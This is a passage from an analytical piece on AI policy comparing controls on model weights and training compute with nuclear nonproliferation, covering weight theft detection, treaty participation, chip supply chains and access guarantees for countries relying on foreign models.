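A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals on the company's server, so an inspector who finds them there cannot rule out theft. With plutonium, an inspector can rule it out by weighing the store and finding all of it there. Even Kimi K3, when compressed, would fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in little over three hours.

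A country outside an agreement on open weights would do more damage than one outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea left that treaty and built a bomb, but that didn't give other countries nuclear weapons. If one developer outside the open-weights agreement published a dangerous model, anyone with enough hardware could have it the same day. The agreement would therefore need fuller participation than the nuclear treaty has ever had, although a public release would be easy to notice.

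The comparison with nuclear material works better for training. Chips, like nuclear material, come from a short supply chain, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Governments could agree to inspect the biggest training runs and require tests before anyone released the resulting models. Some developers would still evade the controls. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times. The computing power needed for a given ability also tends to fall as methods improve, whereas a bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or uranium.

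Nuclear material was also simpler to control because few organizations have an everyday use for it. Hospitals, universities and software companies have ordinary uses for the same model weights an attacker wants. Countries such as India and South Korea rely on foreign releases, and they would have little reason to join an agreement that kept capable models in two countries unless it guaranteed them access, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members civilian nuclear technology.
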